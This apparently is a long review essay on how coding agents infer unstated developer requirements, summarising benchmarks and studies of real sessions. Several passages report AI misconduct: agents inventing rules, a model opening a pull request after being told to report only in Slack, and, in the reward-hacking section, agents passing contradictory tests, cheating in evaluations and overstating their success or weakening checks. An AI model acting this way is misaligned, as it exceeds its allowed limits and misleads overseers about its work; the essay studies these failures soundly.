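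A bug report also gives the agent less information than a rule. In one task, the simulated user says that a program finished reading a response without releasing its network connection, so it might eventually run out of connections. The full requirement is to close the connection exactly once, whether reading finishes, fails or stops early. An agent can fix and test only the reported case and leave the other two broken.

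Liu and colleagues also tried a plan mode with three of the models. The agent could read, run experiments and ask questions, but it had to write a complete plan before editing anything. This did not raise any model's success rate. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed at 3.1%, Kimi-K3 fell from 21.9% to 17.2%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 25.0% to 21.9%. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

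They take this as evidence that better harnesses cannot make up for what the models lack. A result from one simple plan mode is weak support for such a general claim. Su and colleagues' planning tool, BRIEF, greatly increased the number of correct repairs, but it checks each plan against the evidence and starts with a failing test and the location of the fault. A plan mode with a similar check might have done better here.

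### An audit of 100 failures

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts in the partial condition and assigned each a main cause. The sample covered the eight strong models and four small ones.

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent made up a rule and kept to it, although the project documents a different one | 25 |
| The agent replayed a record that showed the violation, but never fixed it | 21 |
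| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief, although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have revealed the requirement | 5 |
| The agent broke something that had been working | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24 |

Liu and colleagues class the first five causes, which account for 72 of the 100 failures, as poor use of evidence. The small models had 18 of the failures and broke down in 14 of them. The strong models had the other 82, at least 68 of which involved poor use of evidence.

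In 21 of these cases, the agent's own replay had already shown the violation, so reading more of the project would not have been enough for the agent to succeed. It may not have recognised what the output meant, or it may have recognised the problem and failed to act on it. The audit does not separate these possibilities, though only the first is a failure to infer what the project requires.

### How often do real requests leave things out?

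Because Liu and colleagues designed the TiGanEval requests to be incomplete, they also looked at real requests. They randomly sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. The sessions averaged 17 user messages. Human annotators judged that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions, 52% could have been inferred before the user stated them.

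For the second figure, the annotators counted a requirement as inferable if *any* earlier part of the session pointed to it, including errors and results from the agent's own work. Even a perfect agent therefore might not have been able to infer half of the missing requirements at the start. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, which can make a requirement look more obvious than it was at the time. Even by this generous standard, 48% of the later requirements had to come from the developer.

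### Inferring too much

An agent that treats a request as evidence can also infer wrongly what the user wants. Suppose the shop's logs list customers who paid but never received their orders because of the lost replies. An agent adding the retry module might assume the owner would want to refund these customers, and do so, when the owner might have preferred to ship the goods. Inferring that it must charge each order once only limits how the agent does the requested work, whereas sending refunds is an action that nobody requested and that may be hard to undo.

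Agents overreach in practice. In UnderSpecBench, they often changed objects nobody had asked them to touch, and the largest group of failures in the TiGanEval audit came from agents following rules they had made up. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI model that found a way to improve results on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. The model followed the benchmark's public instructions and opened a pull request. Those instructions were good evidence of how people normally submit results, but the user had already told the model to report its results only in Slack.

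Evidence from a project should sometimes override a request. The owner of the checkout explicitly asked the agent to pay again, which would have been wrong for most of the timed-out orders. In another TiGanEval request, the user proposes splitting database commands at every comma, which fails when a quoted value contains a comma. Both methods would defeat the user's own purpose. In the Slack case, by contrast, the user had set a limit on what the agent could do. An agent has more reason to question a method that will not work than to set aside a limit, because the user may have had a reason for the limit that is not in the project's files.

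Prompts may not fully control how far an agent goes beyond a request. Even when told to infer nothing, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met all five requirements on its first submission in 12 of the 64 tasks. Each request covered at most two requirements, so the model met at least three unstated ones each time. The extra work was useful in these cases, but a user who wanted only the requested change might not have welcomed it.

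TiGanEval is not designed to measure this danger. Its checks cover the five things each project needs, so an agent that also made unwanted changes would lose credit only if those changes broke one of the five. UnderSpecBench does penalise unwanted changes, but its vaguest instructions can fit several objects, and nothing in the system shows which one the user means. In those cases the agent should usually stop and ask, whereas in TiGanEval the evidence always shows what is required, so the agent should keep looking. Training only on tasks like those in TiGanEval could encourage overreach, while training only on vague instructions like those in UnderSpecBench could make agents stop too readily.

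In ordinary work, an agent does not know in advance whether it can find an unstated requirement in the project, but it can investigate without acting on everything it finds. For example, an agent that discovers unshipped orders while adding a retry module can tell the owner and let them decide about refunds.

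## What if developers learn what they want only by seeing the code?

Some intent forms only during the work, so an agent cannot infer it or ask for it beforehand. The shop owner may have no opinion about refunding the customers with unshipped orders until the agent reports those orders. Asking about refunds at the start would have achieved nothing, because neither the owner nor the agent knew the orders existed.

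Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* that this is normal in software. The accepted method at the time was to specify completely what a system should do before working out how to build it. Swartout and Balzer argued that this order fails because builders run into practical limits that force them to change the specification, and because nobody can foresee everything that a specification for a large system implies.

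Swartout and Balzer's example is a machine that sorts packages by sliding them down branching pipes, with switches that steer each package to its bin. The obvious specification is that every package reaches the right bin. But packages slide at different speeds, and if one catches up with another, there is no time to move the switch between them. The specification has to allow for some misrouted packages, and someone has to decide what should happen to them. Swartout and Balzer concluded that a specification is the part of a design that people have already settled, and the implementation is the part they have yet to settle.

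Brooks took a similar view and recommended prototypes that clients could try out. These arguments are based on experience and don't show how much of developers' intent forms only after they see code in ordinary work with an agent.

### Withheld, forgotten and unformed intent

A requirement can arrive late for different reasons. Suppose the owner asks an agent to email every customer whose order is late.

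| State of the intent | Example | Effect of a question at the start | Effect of a first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld: the owner knows it but does not say it | The emails must be in French, which seems too obvious to mention | The owner says so | The owner says so, and the agent rewrites the emails |
| Forgotten: the owner knows it but does not have it in mind | Wholesale customers have agreed to longer delivery times | Helps only if the question touches on wholesale customers | The owner sees a wholesaler on the list and remembers |
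| Unformed: the owner has not decided | How many days late an order must be | The owner guesses at a number | The owner sees 400 names, most of them one day late, and settles on three days |

A fuller request would fix the first problem, but the owner could not have written a request that fixed the last one. All three look the same in a record of the session, because in each case the agent starts work and the owner then adds a requirement. It is therefore hard to tell from such records how much intent was unformed.

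### What users do in recorded sessions

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects. The September 2026 version contains over 229,000 user messages. Developers opted in by installing a tool from the company Entire.io, which saves each session and links it to the code the developer later committed (recorded in the project's history).

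In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%, far below the rate Anthropic reported for the most complex goals.

Baumann and colleagues count three things as pushback: rejecting the work, reporting that it fails, and correcting it. These don't always mean that the agent misread the user, so the results don't show that agents misread users half the time. A user who writes that the program still crashes is usually reporting a technical failure. Corrections include both reminders of instructions the agent ignored and changes of mind by the user. The labels are also rough, because a small language model assigned them, and it agreed with people on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

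Another set of labels describes the user's behaviour over a whole session. "Mind changers", who switch goals partway through, appear in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and in 8.0% of the others. The most common type is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects the details. Users therefore seldom change what they are building, but they often add or adjust details of how it should work. The transcripts do not show whether they had those details in mind from the start.

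Of all the code the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in the users' commits. Users chose not to keep most of the rest, though some of it may have been useful drafts that taught them something.

These users are not typical of all developers. They are early adopters of a new tool, and they work in public. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and about 16% come from Entire.io's own project. The collection also leaves out sessions in which the user gave up and committed nothing, so it probably makes agents look more successful than they are.

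Late messages also occur outside open-source work. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes two benchmarks of tasks rebuilt from real sessions, including one benchmark drawn from enterprise work. For 87.6% of the tasks, at least one requirement came from a message after the first. About 14% of the tasks in each benchmark spanned several sessions.

### Nineteen developers and 33 issues

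Transcripts show what users typed but not what they were thinking. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers think aloud as they worked with an agent on 33 open issues in projects they had all contributed to before. They used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in sessions of about an hour.

Developers resolved 16 of 29 issues, not counting four that they dropped for outside reasons. Some gave the agent the whole issue at once and succeeded on 38% of those issues. Others requested one step at a time, checking each result before continuing, and succeeded on 83%. It is hard to work out from the paper's other counts how many issues each percentage covers, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

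Developers also did better when they told the agent things that were not in the issue or the test output, such as the project's usual practice for version limits. They resolved 14 of 22 issues when they did this and two of seven when they did not. They included such knowledge in 49% of prompts that asked for a new change and 65% of prompts that asked the agent to refine one. Seeing the agent's attempt seems to have reminded them of things to mention. Most of this knowledge looks like forgotten or withheld intent, since the developers already knew how their projects worked.

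One developer's reaction to a working fix comes closer to unformed intent: "it works, but its not really what I want".

The developers chose their own way of working, so these comparisons don't show that working in steps caused the success. Someone who already understands an issue well can divide it up more easily and would probably have done better anyway. Most of the developers were also new to Cursor, and the model they used is now very old. A current agent would resolve more issues in one attempt, but it would still lack knowledge that developers haven't written down.

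### What late requirements do to the code

*The 2× Rework Tax* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study by Jiang, Cheng and colleagues of 3,553 SWE-chat sessions. The researchers replayed the agent's edits to reconstruct the code at each moment, and used two language models to find messages that introduced a requirement after editing had begun. Between 18% and 22% of suitable sessions contained at least one such message. This is far below 87.6%, partly because a message sent after the opening one can still arrive before any editing.

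In the five edits after a late requirement, agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of their own code, compared with 29.4 lines after comparable edits in the same sessions with no new requirement. Late requirements therefore roughly doubled the rework (ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). A stricter way of matching the edits lowered the ratio to 1.66, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.71, which just includes 1, or no effect. The line counts are too high because the method can mistake moved or reformatted code for deleted code.

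Of the late requirements, 48.7% narrowed what the agent could do, 32.1% added something, and only 10.7% contradicted an earlier instruction. This is consistent with SWE-chat, where mind changers were also rare.

The study also attributed 82.1% of the requirements to the user's preference, 16.0% to the user seeing the implementation and 1.9% to outside events. A preference can form while someone watches the work, and people often don't explain what prompted it. The 82.1% therefore doesn't support Vaughan's conclusion that users could nearly always have stated these requirements at the start. The 16.0% is better read as the share of requirements where the user's reaction to the code was visible.

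Jiang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on 25 tasks, in which agents received a constraint either at the start or in a second round. Agents that received it late reworked an average of 9.3 lines in the second round, compared with 0.1 for those that had it from the start. Final test correctness was only slightly lower with the delay (92.9%) than without it (95.0%), and one of the two agents changed fewer lines over both rounds when the constraint came late.

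In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues warned some agents that a constraint would arrive in the next round, but not what it would be. They detected no reduction in rework. The estimated difference was 0.16 lines, and the confidence interval extended only about one line at its widest, so a large benefit is unlikely on tasks like these. Without knowing the constraint, the agents had little to prepare for. An owner who tells an agent "I may have more rules later" should likewise expect little or no reduction in rework.

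### Revealing requirements one at a time

Those experiments held back a single constraint, whereas *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) held back most of the task. The researchers took 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks and gave the full requirements to a simulated user, which opened with a short, vague request. After each message from the agent, the simulated user could search the agent's files and read its changes. It then criticised the work and revealed another requirement, until it had revealed them all. The researchers based its terse, demanding manner on the expert nitpickers in SWE-chat.

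The same tests and grading rules applied to both versions of each task.

| Model | Success with full information | Success with gradual requirements | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | $2.96 → $6.10 |

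The two strongest models' success rates fell by about half, even though they were good at finding out what the user wanted. Some of the best models' first plans covered more than 80% of the task's goals, although the scoring was generous. By the end, GPT-5.5 and both Claude models had addressed over 90% of the goals on average but still failed most of the tasks.

GPT-5.5 classified the reasons for 287 failures. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs, and another third were for requirements that the agent had received earlier but never implemented. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%. A further 12% were for a flaw in the benchmark: the simulated user had never revealed the requirement. The main new difficulty was apparently keeping track of many instructions while rewriting code, more than understanding each one.

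The simulated user's demanding manner was only a small part of the problem. When a more neutral simulated user supplied requirements on request, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each succeeded on 29.3% of tasks, still far below their results with full information.

SWE-Interact does not test unformed intent, because its simulated user has a complete list of requirements from the start and withholds it. The benchmark does not let the user add a requirement that was not on the list or drop one that turns out to be unnecessary, as real developers may do when they change their minds after seeing a draft.

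### Replaying real sessions

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated users on real ones. The researchers searched 11,260 recorded sessions for ones they could rebuild and score, and kept 109. For each session, the simulated user has the original person's later requests and a description of the conditions that prompted them. It speaks only when the new agent's work meets one of those conditions. For example, if the original user objected because the agent had skipped a test, the simulated user should object only if the new agent skips it too.

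The benchmark measures both final success and how much steering each agent needed. Telling an agent that its work is wrong counts as 1, and hinting at doubt counts as 0.2, so one correction and two hints would score 1.4.

| Model | Success rate | Average correction score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
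| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Among the seven models tested, those that succeeded more often needed less correction (a correlation of −0.92). This is partly almost automatic, since an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. Even the best model still needed more than one correction per task.

These success rates are not comparable with those from SWE-Interact. The tasks differ, and Wu and colleagues did not run a full-information condition, so their results do not measure how much late requirements lower success rates. Their scoring also penalised every agent for lacking some things a patch cannot contain, such as an explanation to the user. The patches from the original sessions passed only about 78% of the time.

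### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Wu and colleagues asked four people to compare pairs of sessions and pick the one with the real user. The judges chose the simulated user 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulated users sounded human, but their replies could still differ from what the real user would have wanted.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested this more directly on 89 recorded sessions. Several simulated users received the conversation up to each real reply, and a language model rated how closely each simulated reply matched the real one. The paper's own simulated user design lists each outcome the user wanted, what would satisfy it, and what led the user to raise it.

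They also checked whether simulated users notice better work. They told one agent to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. If the simulated users are realistic, the second agent should satisfy them more easily and win well over half of the comparisons.

| Simulated user | Similarity to the real reply (0–100) | Wins for the agent that avoided the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
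| SWE-Interact's design | 35.0 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together's design | 51.3 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf's design | 53.2 | 66.3% |

Only the result for SWE-WhatIf differed significantly from chance. The SWE-Interact design often led to requests for extra work that the real user never wanted. The SWE-Together design, by contrast, let the agent continue at some point where the real user had stepped in. This happened in 96% of its replays, because no recorded message fitted the new situation.

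Kim and colleagues were testing their own design against rivals, and they ran every design on one fairly small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the original benchmarks' simulated users may do better. The low scores are still a reason to doubt the precise numbers from both benchmarks. If SWE-Interact's simulated user demands work that real people would not, agents may fail more often on that benchmark than they would with a real person.

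In a study of the best of these designs, the 16 developers it imitated said that 49% of its replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. None of the simulated users can edit the code, either, whereas real users made their own changes to the project in 59% of SWE-chat sessions, according to *SWE-Touch*.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user requests only what the real user requested, even if a different draft would have given that person new ideas. Their data suggest that such ideas are common. In 23 of 58 tasks, the user had at least one wish that arose only because of something in the session, such as a test result that suggested another change.

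Which agent did best also depended on how detailed the opening request was. Among five models, GPT-6 Sol ranked first on tasks with detailed requests and third on tasks with brief ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third on the detailed tasks and first on the brief ones. These rankings are tentative because there were only 26 detailed and 32 brief tasks, but they suggest that developers who work out requirements along the way may choose the wrong agent if they rely on a benchmark with complete instructions.

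### Specify first, or show a draft?

Developers can deal with late requirements by writing more down before the agent starts, as in spec-driven development, or by having the agent produce something quickly and reacting to it.

The controlled experiments support stating whatever the developer already knows at the start. When given all the requirements at once, the strongest models on SWE-Interact succeeded about twice as often, and the agents that Jiang and colleagues tested had almost nothing to redo. Constraints deserve particular attention because they were the most common late requirement. But all of these experiments used requirements that somebody had already worked out, so they cannot show that a developer would have found the same ones by spending longer on the request.

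Developers still think of new requests when they follow a strict process. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) reports an audit of nine features built with a process that required changes to be declared in the specification in advance. Most of the undeclared changes came from the authors' own requests during the work and from the surrounding environment, and only one came from the coding agent.

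The evidence for drafts is weaker but more realistic. Developers in the Microsoft study did better when they worked in steps, and they supplied more of their knowledge after seeing an attempt. Similarly, people in the TiCoder experiment were better at judging proposed results than at supplying their own. In the SWE-chat sessions that Liu and colleagues sampled, about half of the later requirements could come only from the user, so some exchange was unavoidable. No study here randomly assigned developers to either write a full specification or react to drafts.

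A draft can be a plan instead of working code. In SWE-chat, presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of all agent actions but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupted. Users often read the plan and redirected the agent before it changed any code. A plan is easy to discard, but users can judge some things only by trying the program.

Drafts help developers learn what they want only if they examine them. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they and the agent both wrote code. The higher rate could mean the agent's code was better or users checked it less. Small drafts are easier to check. In the Microsoft study, developers stopped the agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, compared with 9% of shorter ones.

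After several rounds, the agent also needs an up-to-date list of requirements, because forgotten requirements caused many failures in SWE-Interact. In an article on an experiment called SpecPath, Vaughan (2026) recommends having the agent list the final requirements for the developer to check before it implements them. This would let the developer catch a requirement they had cancelled but the agent still planned to build.

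The best approach depends on what the developer can know in advance and how serious a wrong draft would be. Rules for rounding prices or protecting card details belong in the opening request, since the owner can state them and might not notice a violation by looking at the result. So do instructions for work that is hard to undo, such as sending emails or deleting data. For a new sales report or a page layout, the owner will probably learn more from a rough version than from spending another hour on the request.

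Bug repair is usually closer to the first group, because somebody has already seen the program's behaviour and decided it is wrong. Developers in the Microsoft study used an average of 6.3 prompts for a bug and 11.2 for a new feature. Some repairs still involve an undecided question. In the scikit-learn issue, for example, the user had no reason to have a view on what `check_array` should do with letters. A short plan describing the effect on other code would let a maintainer decide that before the agent edits the function.

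## Is intent the central difficulty, or is something else?

Roychoudhury argues that working out what developers want is the core difficulty of software engineering. There are several other explanations of why agents fail. Agents may understand a long task but be unable to carry it out. People may be unable to check all the code that agents write. Agents may know what the user wants but satisfy the tests instead. Or the problem may be temporary, because better models will solve it without any special effort. All of these can be partly true, so the dispute is mostly about how much each one matters.

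### Failing to carry out the task

*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists nine challenges that affect many kinds of software work. They include planning long tasks, handling large codebases, using tools well and reasoning through complex logic. Only one of the nine, collaboration between people and AI, is close to the problem of intent. If the list is a fair guide, agents that knew every requirement would still fail often.

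A list of challenges does not measure how much each one matters. TiGanEval, whose opening requests omit most of the requirements, allows a rough estimate, because Liu and colleagues ran each model on the same tasks with complete and incomplete requests. Suppose an agent with an incomplete request has to recover all the missing requirements and then write code that meets them. In that case:

success with the partial request = chance of recovering the intent × chance of success once the intent is known

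If success with full information is a good measure of the last term, dividing the success rate without full information by the rate with it gives the chance of recovering the intent.

| Model and tasks | Partial request, first submission | Full information | Estimated chance of recovering the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, all tasks | 10.9% | 64.1% | 17% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro, all tasks | 28.1% | 81.3% | 35% |
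| GPT-5.6-Sol, software only | 17.5% | 82.5% | 21% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro, software only | 40.0% | 95.0% | 42% |

By this estimate, GPT-5.6-Sol recovered the whole intent on about one task in six and MiMo-v2.6-Pro on about one in three. Both models were much better at carrying out requirements they were given, so recovering intent was the larger obstacle on these tasks. The estimates are low partly because a single missed requirement counts as failure.

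The calculation depends on three assumptions, and none of them is quite true:

- *An agent carries out requirements equally well whether it worked them out or received them.* In the audit of 100 failures, 21 agents had replayed a record that showed the violation and never fixed it. Investigating also uses up part of the agent's budget of 120 turns. If agents do worse with requirements they had to discover, the true chance of recovery is higher than the estimate.
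- *Intent is no easier to recover on tasks that are easy to carry out.* If the easy tasks also have the clearest records, the estimate is too high. In the extreme case, where GPT-5.6-Sol recovered the intent only on tasks it was certain to complete, the true figure would be 10.9% instead of 17%.
- *An agent never succeeds without inferring the missing requirements.* When Liu and colleagues told MiMo-v2.6-Pro to infer nothing, it still succeeded on 10.9% of tasks. Some of its other successes may also owe more to ordinary good practice than to evidence in the project.

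Long tasks give mixed evidence about execution. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. METR (2026) reports that current agents can complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. The original program defines exactly what the new one should do, so agents can evidently carry out very long tasks when the goal is exact, though not necessarily every time.

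Agents do worse when they have to build a whole project from a vague request. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), agents can question a simulated user as they work, and the best of six models achieved an overall rate of 38.2%. *ICAE-Bench* notes that this result alone cannot show whether agents missed requirements or implemented them poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest semantic score but came fifth overall, and the paper concludes that recovering more information is not a reliable sign of correct code. Similarly, the best agents in SWE-Interact addressed over 90% of the user's goals but failed most of the tasks.

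### Why planted gaps cannot show how common gaps are

Every TiGanEval request has a deliberate gap, so the benchmark can measure how much damage such gaps do but not how often they occur in real requests.

HiL-Bench has the same limitation, and its selection rules add to it. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models passed it without asking at most 5% of the time, which removed tasks where the gap was harmless. They also required at least one model to solve the task nearly 90% of the time with full information, which removed tasks that were hard to carry out. They conclude that the binding constraint is judgement about when to ask, not raw capability. That is true of the tasks they kept, but they had already excluded those on which capability would have been the constraint. SWE-bench Verified has the opposite bias, because its reviewers tried to remove every unclear issue.

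Deletion also limits the kinds of gap a benchmark contains, because designers remove requirements that matter and that someone has already worked out. Real users often leave out details that any sensible agent would fill in correctly, and they also leave out decisions they have not yet made. Benchmarks built by deletion contain few examples of either.

The frequency of gaps makes a large difference to the argument. Suppose some requests have gaps as damaging as TiGanEval's and the rest are complete. GPT-5.6-Sol fails on 35.9% of tasks with complete requests, and the gaps add 53.2 percentage points. If a share *g* of requests has such gaps, they cause this share of all failures:

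53.2*g* ÷ (35.9 + 53.2*g*)

For MiMo-v2.6-Pro the gaps also add 53.2 points, but the model fails on only 18.7% of tasks with complete requests.

| Requests with such gaps | Failures due to gaps, GPT-5.6-Sol | Failures due to gaps, MiMo-v2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in TiGanEval | 60% | 74% |
| 56% | 45% | 61% |
| 10% | 13% | 22% |

In the SWE-chat sample, annotators judged 56% of first instructions incomplete. Many of those gaps were probably less damaging than the ones in TiGanEval, which usually omits at least four of five requirements, so the table's middle row is likely too high for ordinary work. The table also shows that intent accounts for a larger share of failures as agents get better at carrying out complete requests.

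Using real issues avoids the problem of planted gaps, but the effect of unclear intent is still hard to isolate. Researchers attributed just over half of SpecRover's failures to ambiguous issues, but did not establish that the ambiguity caused them. Ma and colleagues came closer to a controlled test when they gave Claude Opus 4.8 correct specifications for SWE-bench Verified, which removed well over half of its failures. But some of that help, such as naming the functions to change, went beyond stating what the developers wanted.

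### Checking more code than people can read

Agents can write code much faster than people can read it. One view is that their usefulness is limited by how much of their work people can check and trust.

Gu and colleagues write that moving old code to a new language or system often needs substantial human oversight, because the code may be critical to safety and connect to many other systems. COBOL, a language from 1959, still runs most in-person financial transactions in the United States, but fewer and fewer programmers can read it. An error in translating such code could be dangerous, and it is often hard to tell what business rule the old code implements. They also note that success is difficult to measure when developers reorganise code to make it easier to maintain. Even at the highest level of autonomy in their survey, the AI may ask a person for a final check.

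Better inference of intent would not necessarily reduce this work. Suppose the shop's agent produces 100 patches a day and the owner spends ten minutes checking each one, nearly 17 hours in total. If the agent's error rate falls from one patch in ten to one in 100, the owner still does not know which patch is wrong, so checking takes just as long until the owner trusts the agent enough to skip some of it.

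Independent evidence from 2026 supports parts of this view. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, so passing tests does not remove the need for review. Agents' own reports cannot safely replace review either. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), the research organisation Transluce analysed SWE-chat sessions and found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work, with nearly 2% of cases being severe.

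Rogero also expects that checking code, more than writing it, may increasingly become the bottleneck. The forecast comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. None of this evidence measures how much of their time developers spend on review, or whether that time limits their output.

InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey which found that agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, a company that sells tools for finding the causes of software failures, commissioned the survey from the research firm Coleman Parkes. Undo benefits if customers believe debugging is the bottleneck, so the result deserves less weight than independent evidence.

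Review and intent also overlap, because a reviewer has to compare the code with what it is meant to do. In the TiCoder study, programmers judged about twice as many suggestions correctly after approving two tests, and took no longer. Stating intent precisely made checking easier, at least for short programs. It would help less with a large change, because a reviewer who knows exactly what the code should do still has to read thousands of lines.

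### Knowing what the user wants and doing something else

An agent that understands a request perfectly may still not carry it out. Training often rewards models for passing automatic checks, so it can reinforce any behaviour that passes them, including behaviour the user would reject.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this by making the tests contradict the request. For example, a request might say to refuse buyers under 18 while a test expects the program to accept a 17-year-old. The researchers altered tests this way for tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. They told the agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions.

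GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had changed one expected result, and 54% of those in which they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. It passed only 2.9% of the shorter problems with one changed result.

The 54% figure is better evidence that agents put tests ahead of intent. A single changed test might mean that the developers changed the intended behaviour and updated only the tests, as often happened in the programs that GenProg tried to repair. But two tests that require opposite results can't both match what somebody wants, so an agent that passes both has not found a reasonable reading of the request.

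Clearer instructions helped some models a great deal. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, the strictest wording reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%, while o3 still passed 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting the agent stop and flag the problem for a person reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some apparent disregard for the user's wishes may therefore come from instructions that give an agent no acceptable way to fail. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero, but it also lowered success on the original tasks, probably because tests contain information about what the developers want.

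These results do not show whether a model recognises that it is going against the user. METR tested this more directly in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). After o3 had proposed an improper way to get a high score on one task, METR asked it whether the plan matched the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR concluded that such behaviour no longer comes from a failure to understand what people want. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its conduct did match the user's intention.

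METR also tested different added instructions on one task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to use only methods the task's designer probably intended did not reduce the behaviour. A version that described real scientific consequences still produced it in 14 of the 20 runs. This is strong evidence that stating the intent is not always enough. But METR found the behaviour in only 0.7% of runs on its general set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks where the model could see the whole scoring program. The answers also came after METR had raised the subject, and a model may recognise a violation when asked about it without having considered it beforehand.

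The latest follow-up, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a less clear picture. It examined newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, on cybersecurity tasks, and every model sometimes tried to break the rules. When asked afterwards, the models described their conduct as wrong less than half the time. They often called it allowed, which AISI says may reflect genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often did not mention the violation, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI tested hacking tasks rather than ordinary coding, so the proportions may differ for software maintenance.

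Counts of rule-breaking do not show how often agents knew they were breaking the rules. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating without reference to whether a model understood a task's unwritten expectations, and does not try to determine this. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* focuses on deliberate cases and lists 44, but it can't be used to calculate how often such cases occur because it does not include sessions in which nothing went wrong.

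The problem persists in newer models. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6-Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure reliable. Rogero finds that studies disagree on whether the behaviour increases with capability.

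Agents usually follow rules in routine work. In *AM-Bench*, they complied in 98.7% of runs when the request stated the limits. Those limits seldom prevented agents from finishing the task, since they completed about as many tasks with the limits stated as without them. The contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench*, however, left no legitimate way to pass. Agents' failure to follow instructions they understand is therefore probably a larger problem when they are stuck or can see how their work will be scored than on ordinary requests.

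### Will better models solve it unaided?

Models have become much better at asking for missing information. On the HiL-Bench leaderboard from Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex scores 4.3%, GPT-5.5 scores 39.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 62.3%. Claude Opus rose from 38.3% for version 4.6 to 59.0% for version 5.5. GPT-5.6-Sol scored below GPT-5.5, but the overall rise is far larger than the margins of error of about five points. This is good evidence for the view that the problem will disappear with better models.

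These models improved with some help from HiL-Bench's prompt, which tells agents to ask about anything they cannot resolve. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on HiL-Bench tasks in the harnesses developers use. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in Codex succeeded on 7% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code on 3%. Both models score around 40% on the leaderboard. The two sets of runs may not have used exactly the same tasks, but the difference is too large to ignore.

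The researchers then added a custom tool for asking and instructions about when to ask, without changing the models. Codex rose from 7% to 53%, recovering most of its missing performance, but Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15%. No single set of instructions worked best for both.

One instruction that helped Claude Code on HiL-Bench was to ask even when the codebase implied an answer. This suits the benchmark because its designers made sure that the codebase never contained the answer. In ordinary maintenance, the same instruction would lead the agent to interrupt the developer with questions it could have settled by reading the code.

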